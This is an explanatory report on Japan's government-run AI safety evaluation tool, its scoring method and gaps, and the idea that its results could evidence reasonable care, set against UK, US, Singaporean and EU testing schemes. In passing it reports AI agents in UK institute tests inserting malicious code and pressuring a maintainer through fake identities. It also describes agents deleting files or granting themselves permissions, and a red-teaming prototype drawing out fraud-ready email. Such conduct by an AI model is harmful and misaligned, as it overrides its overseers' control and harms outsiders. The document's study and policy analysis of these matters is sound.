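# Designing a government-run AI safety evaluation environment: its purpose, its uptake, and its results as evidence of due diligence

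## What a public AI safety evaluation environment is, and the question of due diligence

A public AI safety evaluation environment is a set of software, test data and instructions that a government body provides so that companies can test and score the safety of their AI systems. The Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), a small public body that develops evaluation methods, has offered its "AI Safety Evaluation Environment" free online since September 2025. Britain's AI Security Institute publishes a comparable tool called Inspect, and Singapore, the United States and the European Union have their own arrangements for testing or checking AI.

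Nobody in Japan has to use the tool, and no rule gives a company a legal benefit for a good score. In April 2026, a task force of J-AISI and about ten companies suggested that a company whose AI system had caused harm might one day use its evaluation results to show that it had taken reasonable care. The suggestion takes up a few lines in a thirty-page report and has many conditions attached.

### What gets tested

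J-AISI's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026) defines AI safety as a state that combines safety and fairness, privacy, security and transparency, with the aim of reducing the physical, psychological and economic risks of using AI. A safety evaluation is an attempt to find out whether an AI system is in that state. J-AISI divides the evaluation into ten "evaluation perspectives": harmful output, misinformation and manipulation, fairness, high-risk or unintended use, privacy, security, explainability, robustness against odd or hostile input, data quality, and verifiability (whether anyone can check the system at all).

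Much of the work is asking the system questions and comparing its answers with those a safe system should give. The people who build or provide the system normally do this themselves. J-AISI advises them to repeat it, because a new model version or a change in the data can alter the answers. It also accepts that outside evaluators can help where independence matters.

It makes a large difference whether they test an AI model or an AI system. The model is the trained component, which takes in text and produces text. The system is the whole product around it, including the documents it retrieves, the tools it can operate, its filters and its settings. Suppose a pharmacy chain builds a customer chatbot on a large developer's model. Even if the model refuses every request for another person's medical details, the chatbot could still leak them if someone has given it too much access to the prescription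 database. Testing the model alone would not find that fault.

The companies on the task force knew this problem from practice. In the full Japanese report, J-AISI's *AIセーフティ評価環境 検討タスクフォース 検討報告書 (2025年度版)* (2026), they list retrieval results, tool calls, permissions, data flows and monitoring settings as sources of accidents that a model test misses. But they also say a whole system has so many parts that evaluating it can become unmanageable, and they wanted guidance on how much it is reasonable to evaluate.

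J-AISI's tool can test either a model or a system, as long as it works in text. The choice matters a good deal for liability because customers interact with the system. If a pharmacy chain can only produce a score for someone else's model, it has shown little about its own chatbot.

### Tools, testing services, certificates and licences

The Japanese environment is a tool that a company downloads and runs itself, and the company decides who sees the result. J-AISI takes no part in the test, so it cannot vouch for the result.

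In a testing service, someone other than the company runs the test. The American institute has agreements with developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic to test their most capable models before release, and the British one has privileged access to leading models, according to the Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）* (2026), a draft plan for strengthening J-AISI.

A certificate states that a product or organisation meets a published standard. An outside body, or sometimes the maker itself, checks this through a conformity assessment. Companies in Japan can already seek certification under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI inside an organisation. Japan got its first accredited certification body for the standard in January 2026, according to One Asia Lawyers Group's *日本の AI 法制* (2026), a law-firm newsletter on the country's AI legislation. This certificate covers how a company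 manages its AI work, so a buyer can't use it to judge how a particular chatbot answers.

A licence is permission from the state, without which a business may not operate or sell. Japan's AI law contains no licensing scheme.

The government plans for these things separately, but its terms are easy to confuse. The Cabinet Office wants J-AISI to write guides and benchmarks, to test AI itself, and to contribute to a certification scheme, which the roadmap has under study in fiscal 2026 and in place by fiscal 2028. The plan uses the Japanese phrase for "evaluation environment" for both the free tool for companies and a facility that J-AISI has yet to build for third-party testing of advanced AI, so a statement that Japan is "building an evaluation environment" could mean either. J-AISI also has a working group on certification. AISI's *2025年度 適合性評価SWG 活動報告書の公開* describes how the group surveyed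 existing conformity assessment schemes in fiscal 2025 and worked through the case of people and AI systems working as a team.

### J-AISI and a law without penalties

Japan's government set up J-AISI in February 2024, a few months after Britain founded its institute. The secretariat is part of IPA, a public information-technology agency under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency. Twelve ministries and agencies and five related organisations take part in J-AISI's work. J-AISI (2026) describes its role as supporting public and private efforts towards safe AI. It has no power to fine companies, order them to run tests, or take their products off the market.

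J-AISI is also small, with about 30 staff in March 2026, some of them part-time, compared with roughly 200 at the British institute. The Cabinet Office said that J-AISI lacked the people and money to build evaluation tools or carry out evaluations itself, and that in practice it had only produced guides for companies. One example is a tool that automatically checks AI output for harmful content, which J-AISI had paid NEC and other firms to develop and then released under its own name. The description of this tool fits the evaluation environment. J-AISI is set to grow, since the prime minister asked in December 2025 for an institute of 200 people, on the British scale, and the government set aside 8.8 billion yen in a supplementary budget.

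The law around J-AISI is just as light. Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed the AI law in May 2025, and it took full effect on 1 September. The Cabinet Office's *人工知能戦略専門調査会における検討状況について* (2025) gives two reasons for the law: Japan lagged in developing and using AI, and much of the public felt uneasy about the technology. One Asia Lawyers Group reads Article 7 as essentially the only one of the law's 28 articles that addresses businesses. Under it, businesses should try to make active use of AI and must cooperate with government measures. Under Article 16, the state investigates cases in which AI has infringed people's rights and then gives guidance or advice, but the law contains no penalties.

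Two guidelines, neither binding on companies, add detail to the law. The communications and economy ministries published AI Guidelines for Business in 2024 and updated it to version 1.2 in March 2026. Under Article 13 of the law, the government's AI strategy headquarters issued a guideline on appropriate development and use in December 2025. J-AISI based its evaluation guide on the business guidelines and its tool on that guide, so the tool derives from advice that companies may lawfully ignore.

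Ordinary law still applies to a company that ignores it, including the rules on personal data, copyright and compensation for harm. On 9 April 2026, six days before the task force reported, the economy ministry published guidance on how existing civil liability rules apply to the use of AI. If an evaluation result carries legal weight in Japan, it will most likely be in a claim for damages rather than under the AI law.

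Part of this may soon change. *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), from the news agency Jiji Press, reports that on 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill that would add penalties to the AI law and require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. The government had not yet submitted the bill to the Diet. A working group's earlier outline, which the news site 日本時事新聞 covered in *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026), limits the duties to providers of AI capable enough to play a central part in serious harm, such as cyberattacks or terrorism with chemical or nuclear materials. It would penalise those who ignore the state's requests or orders, but not careless development in itself. The outline also gives J-AISI a larger role without defining it. The working group was wary of placing the same duties on firms that only build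 such a model into their own services. If the final law reflects this, the pharmacy chain with its chatbot would probably remain under voluntary rules.

### From guide to task force

J-AISI published the first version of its Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety in September 2024. That year it also published a companion guide to red teaming, which means attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses. Companies had to turn the advice into test questions and data, and J-AISI found that this took specialist knowledge and a lot of trial and error. It released the evaluation environment in September 2025 to reduce that work. The tool puts prepared questions to a system, uses a second AI model (an "AI judge") to mark the answers, and provides a checklist for human evaluators. The code is open source, so companies may adapt it.

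A month later J-AISI and several companies set up the task force to work out how to improve the tool, as J-AISI (2026) explained when it released the results. The full report names eleven members "and others": SB Intuitions, NTT, NTT Data Group, NTT Docomo Business, Citadel AI, NEC, Nomura Research Institute, Fujitsu, Preferred Networks, Microsoft and Ridge-i. Mitsubishi Research Institute ran the secretariat and chaired the discussions, and there was no lead company. J-AISI had looked for firms that knew the AI business and were interested in the tool. Such firms can give well-informed feedback, but nearly all the named members are on the supply side of the market, and none is an insurer, a hospital or a consumer group. One member, NEC, had earlier helped to build a tool for J-AISI.

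The group met monthly from October 2025 to March 2026. Members presented their AI businesses and their difficulties with safety, then tried out the environment and shared their impressions. The secretariat wanted comments on the tool's purpose and gaps more than on its interface. Development work was outside the group's remit, and the group deferred detailed requirements to fiscal 2026 or later.

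The task force also sought views from outside its own ranks, by interviewing four experts:

- Tatsuhiko Inatani, a law professor at Kyoto University, on how much probabilistic risk society and the law will tolerate, and where evaluation tools fit among non-binding rules
- Hiroaki Sakuma, executive director of the AI Governance Association, on what evaluation costs companies and how seriously they take safety
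- Hiroki Habuka, a lawyer who heads the firm Smart Governance and teaches at Kyoto University, on incentives and on arrangements that can keep pace with the technology
- Keiji Tonomura, of the law firm Nagashima Ohno & Tsunematsu, on whether "passing" an evaluation could validly relieve a company of liability

The experts received their questions in advance, so the idea of a legal effect had probably come up before any of them spoke. The task force merged the four sets of answers. It notes that all four or several of the experts agreed on some conclusions, but it records only that someone raised the one about legal responsibility, without saying who or how many.

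### The proposal, in two strengths

On 15 April 2026, J-AISI published the full report in Japanese and summary slides in English. Readers of the two versions could form rather different ideas of what the task force proposed.

The Japanese text describes one possible incentive for companies to use the environment, which depends on two conditions. J-AISI would first have to improve the environment so that its results had more meaning and effect than they do now. Companies would then have to become able to use those results as grounds for showing that they had exercised reasonable care. An appendix on the interviews gives the same conditions but says the value of the results to companies would then increase greatly. At present, J-AISI sets no pass mark and intends the scores mainly for comparing the same system before and after a change. The task force describes its points as material for later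 development, not a decided plan.

The English slides, J-AISI's *AI Safety Evaluation Environment Task Force Study Report (FY2025 Edition) Summary* (2026), present this idea in two ways. One keeps the "if". The other, in a list of insights from the interviews, drops it and turns a possible future benefit into a recommendation: results "should be positioned so that they can serve as evidence" of reasonable due diligence. "Positioning" here means what a public body declares about its environment's purpose, its intended users, and what a result does and does not mean. The full Japanese text is the better guide to what the task force agreed on, since the slides only condense it.

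Even the stronger sentence would have only a modest legal effect, making a result one piece of evidence among others. The task force did not ask for a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from some liability if it meets stated conditions. It also did not ask for a rebuttable presumption, under which a court assumes that the company complied until the other side proves otherwise. It did not specify what score would be good enough or settle whether the evidence was meant for courts, regulators or customers.

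The slides' translation of 合理的注意 as "due diligence" can mislead. The Japanese term literally means "reasonable care", which in negligence law is the level of precaution expected of a careful business in the same position. A business that takes less care than this is negligent and may have to pay for the resulting harm.

Business people more often encounter "due diligence" in company purchases, where the buyer's lawyers and accountants examine the target's contracts and books before signing to protect the buyer from a bad deal. In human rights policy, the term means continually looking for harm to workers and communities in a company's operations and supply chains, and working to stop it. One Asia Lawyers Group offers advice on human rights due diligence in the same newsletter that explains the AI law, so a Japanese compliance officer could easily encounter both uses together.

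The task force uses "due diligence" to mean having taken reasonable care and being able to show it. Careful testing and good records don't always go together. The pharmacy chain may have tested its chatbot thoroughly, but it will struggle to prove its care if it kept no record of which version it tested or what it fixed afterwards. Or it may have records of high scores that all date from before the prescription database was connected, so they don't cover the chatbot with that access.

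## How Japan's evaluation environment turns answers into scores

Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to test its chatbot with J-AISI's tool. Its engineers download the code and connect the chatbot to it. The tool uses only the chatbot's input and output text, so the engineers don't have to describe how the chatbot reaches the prescription database. They can run the whole evaluation from a graphical interface, which makes the tool easier to adopt, according to one comment in the task force's full report.

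The engineers then choose the test data. J-AISI supplies a general-purpose set, which had 258 automated questions and 92 checklist items at release. The chain can instead write its own, loading questions from a CSV file (a plain-text table) and entering checklist items in the interface. It can also combine the two, for example by using its own data for privacy and J-AISI's for everything else. Combining them is probably sensible for a pharmacy, since J-AISI's set averages about 26 automated questions for each of the ten perspectives.

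Each automated question comes with a policy describing how a safe system should respond, rather than a model answer, because a chatbot can phrase a good answer in many ways. For a question about what a neighbour's prescription is for, the policy might be to decline and suggest speaking to a pharmacist. The tool sends the question and passes the reply to the AI judge, which decides whether it follows the policy, all without human intervention. For each perspective, the tool then calculates a figure such as the share of acceptable answers.

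The checklist covers what nobody can find out by questioning a chatbot, such as who runs it and whether the company can account for its decisions. A person fills it in, usually someone who works for the company, so this part of the score depends on that person's knowledge and candour. The tool combines both parts into a score for each of the ten perspectives and plots the scores on a radar chart with ten spokes, where a weak area appears as a dent.

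### The ten perspectives and the 2026 revision

J-AISI issued version 1.20 of its evaluation guide, which defines the ten perspectives, on 7 July 2026. It revised the guide because of the spread of AI agents, which plan and carry out actions by themselves and can affect things outside the conversation. According to the slide summary, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版) 概要* (2026), J-AISI collected more than 200 descriptions of agent risks from 34 publications and turned them into new test items. The table gives one new item for each perspective that received any.

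| Perspective | What a safe system does | Example of an item for agents |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | Withholds information that helps terrorists or criminals, and avoids abusive language | Adapts its output to the user's state and the conversation |
| Misinformation and manipulation | Has a way of checking facts, and leaves users to make up their own minds | Lets people observe high-risk tasks, such as publishing information |
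| Fairness and inclusion | Avoids harmful bias, and writes so that all users can understand | Lets people observe a build-up of one-sided information |
| High-risk and unintended use | Protects safety and rights, and limits the harm if someone misuses it | Tells users that it is a machine and that they may come to depend on it emotionally |
| Privacy | Protects data according to its sensitivity | Has the user's consent for private information it may use |
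| Security | Resists manipulation that would leak secrets, alter the system or stop it | Can reach only the information and tools it needs |
| Explainability | Shows the grounds for its output, as far as is technically reasonable | Lets people observe shifting goals or errors over many steps |
| Robustness | Stays stable when input is hostile, garbled or mistaken | Stays consistent in long exchanges with other agents |
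| Data quality | Uses data in good condition and with a known history | None |
| Verifiability | Allows checks at every stage from training to use | None |

Some of these are much easier to test with automatic questions than others. J-AISI's guide, *AIセーフティに関する評価観点ガイド(第1.20版)* (2026), suggests testing fairness with questions whose answers shouldn't depend on a person's attributes, and checking whether they do. For misinformation, one suggestion is to ask different systems the same factual question and see whether their answers agree in meaning. Verifiability is harder to test by conversation, and the task force includes it among the matters for the checklist. Two equal scores on the radar chart can therefore be based on quite different kinds of evidence.

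Version 1.20 also adds a heading, "observation and control", with two perspectives that apply only to agents. One concerns autonomous behaviour, for instance whether people can notice and stop an agent that deletes files or gives itself more permissions. The other concerns an agent's interactions with the outside world, such as harmful requests to other systems, leaks of confidential information, and physical danger if it operates machinery. J-AISI reasons that design-stage precautions may not cover everything an agent does once it is running, so someone has to monitor it and be able to intervene.

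The tool does not appear to have kept up with the guide. J-AISI's list of publications, which runs to 23 July 2026, shows the tool's release on 12 September 2025 and no later edition, though the list could easily omit small code changes. The guide has covered images since March 2025, but the tool handled only text when it launched six months later. The gap is wider for agents, because a test that reads only text will not detect that an agent has deleted a file unless the agent mentions it. A company could get ten good scores for its agent without examining either of the two perspectives that J-AISI wrote specifically for agents.

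### How the points add up

With the supplied data, J-AISI has set the points for each item according to its importance, and has fixed the balance between the automated part and the checklist. Users can't change either to suit the system they are testing without rewriting the code. With custom data, they can set the balance between the two parts, but every item within a part counts equally, so a company that writes questions about its own risks can't give more weight to the more serious ones.

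If each custom checklist item counts simply as met or unmet, the score for one perspective works out as

score = 100 × (w × a/n + (1 − w) × c/m)

where w is the automated part's share of the score, a is the number of acceptable answers out of n, and c is the number of checklist items met out of m.

Suppose the pharmacy chain writes 40 privacy questions and 10 checklist items, and weights the automated questions at 70% of the score and the checklist at 30%. The chatbot handles 39 questions well, but in the other, a user claims to be a customer's husband and the chatbot lists the wife's prescriptions. The company also misses one checklist item. Its privacy score is 70 × 39/40 + 30 × 9/10, or about 95, so the privacy spoke on the chart is almost full.

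The engineers then fix the leak, but in three other answers the new version fails to explain how customers can have their data deleted. It now has 37 acceptable answers, and its score falls to about 92. The chart shows a small decline, even though the company has removed by far the most dangerous fault.

Weights only partly solve this. If the leak counted five times as much as any other question, the first version would score 89 and the second 92, which puts them in the right order. But 89 still looks like a respectable score, even though the first version discloses prescriptions to strangers.

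Some task force members wanted J-AISI to separate absolute prohibitions from everything else. The report calls these 禁忌肢, a term known from Japan's national examination for doctors, in which a candidate who picks too many forbidden answers fails regardless of total score. The prohibited items would test whether a system reaches a minimum level of safety, and the remaining items would carry points that vary with the use. The pharmacy chain would then see the leak as a failure to reach the minimum, however well the chatbot did on the other items.

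Deciding what belongs on the list is difficult. The task force gives the example of a harmful output that one service must prevent without exception but that poses less risk in another service with different users. Few items would be prohibited in every service, and a common list might well miss the pharmacy's worst failure. Letting companies add their own prohibitions would make the list fit better, but a company could leave off something it expected to fail. The experts the task force interviewed suggested sorting risks by whether they lead directly to legal liability, threaten a company's reputation, or concern a merely desirable standard. This would give J-AISI a reason to put the prescription leak at the top.

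Users also made a simpler request, to see serious alerts first and be able to move from the overview to particular cases. This wouldn't change the score of 95, but it would make the leak much harder to overlook.

### Why there is no pass mark

How safe a system needs to be depends heavily on its use. A privacy score of 95 might be acceptable for a chatbot that suggests recipes but unacceptable for one with access to medical records. J-AISI built the tool for general use, so it set no pass mark and intended the scores mainly for before-and-after comparison.

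This kind of comparison requires less accuracy from the tool. If the AI judge is a little too lenient, it will probably be lenient both times, so the difference between the scores can still be informative. The company has to keep the questions, points and judge the same. It should also compare individual answers, since the pharmacy's total score went down when its chatbot became safer.

But some task force members needed to explain their results to people inside and outside the company, and wanted a fixed standard for doing so. If a score rises from 60 to 75, an engineer can see that a new filter has helped, but a hospital thinking of buying the system wants to know whether 75 is enough. Members described staff who could not be confident in their decisions because nobody had defined how much analysis and testing would satisfy the people they answer to. Many of the companies thought this uncertainty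 could either stall the introduction of AI or let it go ahead without proper examination. All four experts thought the tool might serve as an outside reference point for companies that can't tell what they need to do and how far to go.

The task force nevertheless treats an absolute standard as a medium- to long-term question, perhaps to be approached through shared international benchmarks. The two obstacles it saw were showing that the chosen threshold is valid and getting society to agree on it. J-AISI's English slides describe the second as "building internal consensus", which suggests agreement within an organization, but the Japanese text refers to agreement in society, which is much harder to get.

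The experts interviewed accepted that a single standard for everything would be difficult, but thought J-AISI could set target levels for particular risk scenarios and fields. J-AISI has since published separate evaluation guides for healthcare, in April 2026, and for AI robotics, in July.

A pass mark on the current tool would have another weakness. J-AISI released the test data with the code, according to its annual report for 2025, so a developer could train a model on the questions and score highly without making it much safer. The slides for J-AISI's *JAI-Trust* (2026), a project to build Japanese benchmarks for generative AI, propose hiding both the questions and the marking criteria to avoid this. The planned platform would collect results from many models so that developers could compare their own with the rest, but it would not reveal the verdicts on individual answers, which engineers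 need to fix problems. Ranking well also wouldn't prove that a model is safe enough, since the other models may be poor.

### What the tool misses

Nearly all of these tests are easier to withstand than a determined attack. The tool sends one question at a time, whereas an attacker may use several messages to gain a chatbot's cooperation before asking for the prescription list. The task force suggested having AI agents conduct whole conversations with the system under test, and linking the tool to automated red teaming. It also wanted J-AISI to extend the tool beyond text to images, sound, video, agents and machines that act in the physical world, and to decide which to add first.

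When the tool does find a leak, it can't show what caused it. The same answer can result from the model ignoring an instruction, the search function fetching the wrong record, or someone setting the database permissions too loosely. Members wanted evaluations that take account of how a system is built, so that they could trace a failure to a component. Tracing a failure is harder when several agents share a task, because each may behave acceptably alone and the risk may come from how they work together. It is also unclear what the unit of evaluation should be in such systems.

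A related suggestion was white-box evaluation, which examines the inside of the AI model as well as its answers. It might improve predictions of future risks, but the task force considered it technically difficult and hard to apply widely. It would also do little to help the pharmacy chain if the fault were in the database permissions.

Many AI systems depend on models, software and cloud services that other companies update, sometimes without the operator noticing. An update can change the chatbot's behaviour even if the pharmacy chain changes nothing, and the chatbot's earlier scores may no longer apply. The task force raised, as a question to study, whether the tool could help detect and manage such updates.

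Users were also uneasy about relying on one AI judge, which brings its own biases and some randomness to every verdict. They asked to choose several judges and compare them, and the task force suggested repeating each question and combining the results. Other requests included faster processing, ready-made question sets for different uses, and examples of acceptable and unacceptable answers under medical, legal and financial rules. Some users wanted to be able to delete old results, which would help engineers clear out failed runs but make it harder for a company to present its results later as a complete history.

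The fixed list of questions may be the hardest limitation to remove. It can't cover risks that its writers did not foresee, and attackers can find ways around it. Some task force members therefore proposed having an AI judge assess a system's behaviour against general principles instead of a prepared policy for each question. They took the idea from Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method in which a model criticises and corrects its own answers according to written principles. The task force saw this as a long-term addition to the fixed questions, not a replacement.

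Another public body, the communications research institute NICT, is building a system that writes new questions itself. In October 2026 it announced plans to put the system into practical use with Preferred Networks, a member of the task force, and the cloud company Sakura Internet. 日本時事新聞's *生成AIを「きわどい質問」で点検し続ける基盤、来年度の運用目指す NICT・PFN・さくら* (2026) describes two working prototypes. One generates risky requests and judges the replies. When prompted for a deceptive email in the name of an invented authority, a publicly available model wrote text that could have been used for investment fraud. The other prototype compares a model's statements with large numbers of web pages to find factual errors. Sakura hopes to begin operating the system in fiscal 2027, and the communications ministry has requested about 46 billion yen for its development that year.

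Fresh questions are much harder to memorise than a published set, but they also make it harder to compare a system before and after a change, because a higher score might only mean that the second batch was easier. Sakura plans to study how to keep the results valid as the evaluation continues.

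## Choosing what the environment is for

Whether a public body should publish its test questions, keep them fixed or set a pass mark depends on how it wants to use the results. J-AISI's stated aims for its tool are modest. It wants the tool to make its guides easier for companies to apply, and it expects the tool to help in talks with foreign institutes by showing them how Japan's approach works in practice. Neither aim involves proving anything to a customer, an authority or a court.

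Under the task force's idea about reasonable care, the tool would therefore serve a purpose that J-AISI did not design it for. In February 2026 the international network of AI institutes, to which J-AISI belongs, agreed that evaluators should have a clear purpose. A public environment can serve roughly four purposes.

| Purpose | Who runs the test | Who sees the result | What a good result means | What the state pays for |
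|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment tool | The company | The company, and anyone it chooses to show | The system did well on the questions the company asked | Software, test data and their upkeep |
| State testing service | A public institute | The institute and the developer, sometimes the public | The institute found few problems among the risks it looked for | Expert staff, computing power and secure facilities |
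| Basis for certification | An accredited body, or in some schemes the company | The company and the certifier; customers usually see only the certificate | The product or organisation met a published standard when someone checked it | Work on standards and supervision of certifiers; companies pay for the checks |
| Condition of market access | An authority, an approved body, or the company under legal rules | The authority | The company may sell or release the product | Supervision, enforcement and appeals, plus any tests the state runs itself |

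### Tools for self-assessment

The UK AI Security Institute made its testing software, Inspect, open source in April 2024. The institute says testers can use it to write prompts, give a model tools, hold multi-turn conversations and have another model grade the answers. The Japanese task force wants J-AISI's tool to support longer conversations too. But Inspect is for people who design tests, so a pharmacy chain that has never tested an AI system would probably find J-AISI's ready-made questions more useful.

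Singapore's AI Verify relies more on documents. Two Singaporean authorities launched it in 2022, made the code open source in 2023 and extended it to generative AI in May 2025, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework*. It has 106 checks under 11 principles, and each check links a principle to an outcome, a process for achieving the outcome, and evidence that the company follows the process. Under transparency, for example, one outcome is that users receive the information they need about the system. The process is to write a policy on communicating with consumers, and the evidence is the policy document.

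With these checks, the pharmacy chain could show that it had a rule about telling customers how to delete their data. The chain would still have to question the chatbot to find out whether it gave customers the right answer. Singapore offers separate software for this called Project Moonshot, an open-source toolkit that the AI Verify Foundation released for testing applications of large language models before and after launch.

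A tool like this costs the state fairly little, and any number of companies can use it at once. A company can test its whole system without giving confidential data to anyone, and its engineers can ask the questions they least want a customer to ask. The drawback is that the company picks the questions, fills in the checklist and decides who sees the results.

The AI Verify Foundation says its framework is for developers and owners of AI applications, compliance teams, external auditors, and policymakers. An auditor could use the framework to check a company's claims independently, which makes it more useful as evidence than a checklist for engineers alone. But the foundation also invites companies to "Show Your AI Is Responsible, Safe, and Aligned with Global Standards", and a company can't show that its AI is safe by completing a checklist about itself. The framework is mapped to ISO/IEC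 42001, but using it isn't certification under that standard.

### Testing by a public institute

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests developers' most capable models, mainly for national security risks such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Desmarais reports in *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to US government AI testing programme* that CAISI had renegotiated the 2024 agreements without explaining what had changed.

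NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* lists the agreements' aims as sharing information, "driving voluntary product improvements" and helping the government understand what AI can do. Developers often supply models with some or all safeguards removed, which lets evaluators find out what a model could do for someone who got past its refusals. It also means the tested model may be quite different from the product on sale.

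The UK AI Security Institute, originally called the AI Safety Institute, began testing in November 2023 with a mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. It tests models before and after release and works with developers to strengthen their safeguards, according to the government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. It also publishes some findings about named models. In 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of its simulated multi-step cyberattacks from start to finish.

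A finding like that is useful to governments and security teams, but it does not determine whether OpenAI should sell the model. The UK AI Safety Institute made this clear early on in *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024). *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations* (Buckley, 2024) summarises the institute's position that its tests give early warning of possible harm but do not label a system "safe" or "unsafe". The institute is not a regulator and calls itself a "supplementary layer of oversight". Developers decide whether to release their models.

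The great advantage of such a service is that developers don't evaluate their own systems, but it doesn't scale well. CAISI has about 60 staff and had completed a little over 40 evaluations by May 2026. An institute of that size can examine the few models that many companies build on, but it could hardly test every chatbot in Japanese retail. Cheaper tests may not solve this. In July 2026 the British institute warned that low-budget tests can understate a model's cyber capabilities and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

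Running a testing service also exposes the government to risks that companies would bear if they ran a downloadable tool themselves. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes routine tests at the British institute in which AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to press the project's maintainer to approve it. A public body that runs tests like these has to prevent them from harming outsiders.

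A voluntary service also depends on developers continuing to provide access, which another government can disrupt. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with the British institute, but dropped the request in October 2026, according to a Telegraph story relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Until then, the institute risked having fewer new models to test, even though its expertise had not changed.

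In June 2026 the American government added a second, more secretive scheme. The executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) has the National Security Agency use classified benchmarks to decide which models have advanced cyber capabilities. Developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Officials finished the details on 3 August but did not immediately explain what they would measure or how they would report results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). The White House had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

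There are good reasons to keep test questions about cyberattacks secret. But if the criteria are secret too, outsiders can't tell what a result means, and a developer would struggle to use it as evidence of care. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the models, while government agencies keep the final decision.

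### Certificates, and the standard behind them

Certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 cover how an organisation manages AI. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42007, is meant to provide a high-level framework for conformity assessment of AI systems themselves. A technical committee on AI is drafting it with CASCO, the conformity assessment committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). It was still in development in March 2026, so a pharmacy chain could not yet rely on it.

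Even when finished, a high-level framework won't determine how many prescription leaks are acceptable. Someone will have to write detailed requirements for each kind of system, and certifiers will need suitable tests. J-AISI's tool might become one of those tests. J-AISI staff already serve as secretaries for the joint working group behind ISO/IEC 42007 and chair Japanese drafting committees for two related standards. Each of those committees met six times in a year just to prepare a draft.

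J-AISI has also worked with Kyoto University to study whether conformity assessment can provide evidence that a law is working. This use differs from the one the task force had in mind. A government might want to know whether companies in general follow a rule, while a company in court would want to show what it did about one product.

Certificates appeal to buyers because they are easy to compare. A hospital doesn't have to understand every test if it trusts the standard and the certifier, and companies that want certificates can pay for the checks. But testing methods may not yet justify that trust. The UK AI Security Institute considers the science "too nascent for independent evaluations to act as a 'certification' function", meaning that testers can't yet give confident assurances that a system is safe. The institute has a large staff and access to unreleased models, so its judgment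 is a strong warning to anyone planning to issue certificates based on J-AISI's published questions.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British institute models to test but objected that its methods differed from those of its American counterpart, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. The difference matters less if an institute is only looking for faults, since two sets of tests may find more faults than one set. It would be a serious problem if one institute certified a model that the other refused to certify.

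Singapore accredits firms that test AI systems, which is easier than certifying that the systems themselves are safe. Between March and May 2025, its Global AI Assurance Pilot paired companies that used generative AI with specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation has since launched a programme that accredits such firms if they show technical competence, operational readiness, sound finances and good standing, and the first firms have received accreditation. A customer can thus learn that a competent firm tested a chatbot, without anyone having to define a safe chatbot in general. But the accreditation covers only the tester, so the company still has to show what the tester examined and found.

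### Testing as a condition of sale

The American executive order explicitly rules out this purpose. Nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Under another clause, the order creates no right or benefit that anyone can enforce against the government or another person. A developer therefore doesn't need a test result to release a model, and it can't use its participation to claim legal protection under the order.

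A voluntary scheme can become close to a requirement in practice. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the US scheme "voluntary in form" but points to the classified benchmarks and the review period before release as significant new mechanisms. If large customers came to expect the review, developers might feel unable to skip it. The same could happen in Japan if hospitals or ministries started asking every bidder for a J-AISI score, even though J-AISI never set a pass mark.

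Some American politicians want the government to be able to block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would grant this power, override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that senators were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

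That last idea is closer to the Japanese proposal than a release test is. Under both, a company would have to show its precautions, and test results could be part of the proof. An American official could ask for this proof at any time, whereas a Japanese company would probably produce its results after an accident, when it needed a defence.

The best argument for compulsory testing is that voluntary schemes don't cover companies that refuse to take part. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups made this argument in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents. They wrote that voluntary commitments to transparency "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for binding standards set by the government and mandatory audits by independent evaluators.

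Two weeks later President Trump and the heads of leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes independent audits, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). As debate continued in Congress, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, proposed principles on 7 October for legislation that would give the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The EU has gone further. Its AI Act will require a conformity assessment before certain high-risk systems can be sold, though the maker can often carry it out itself.

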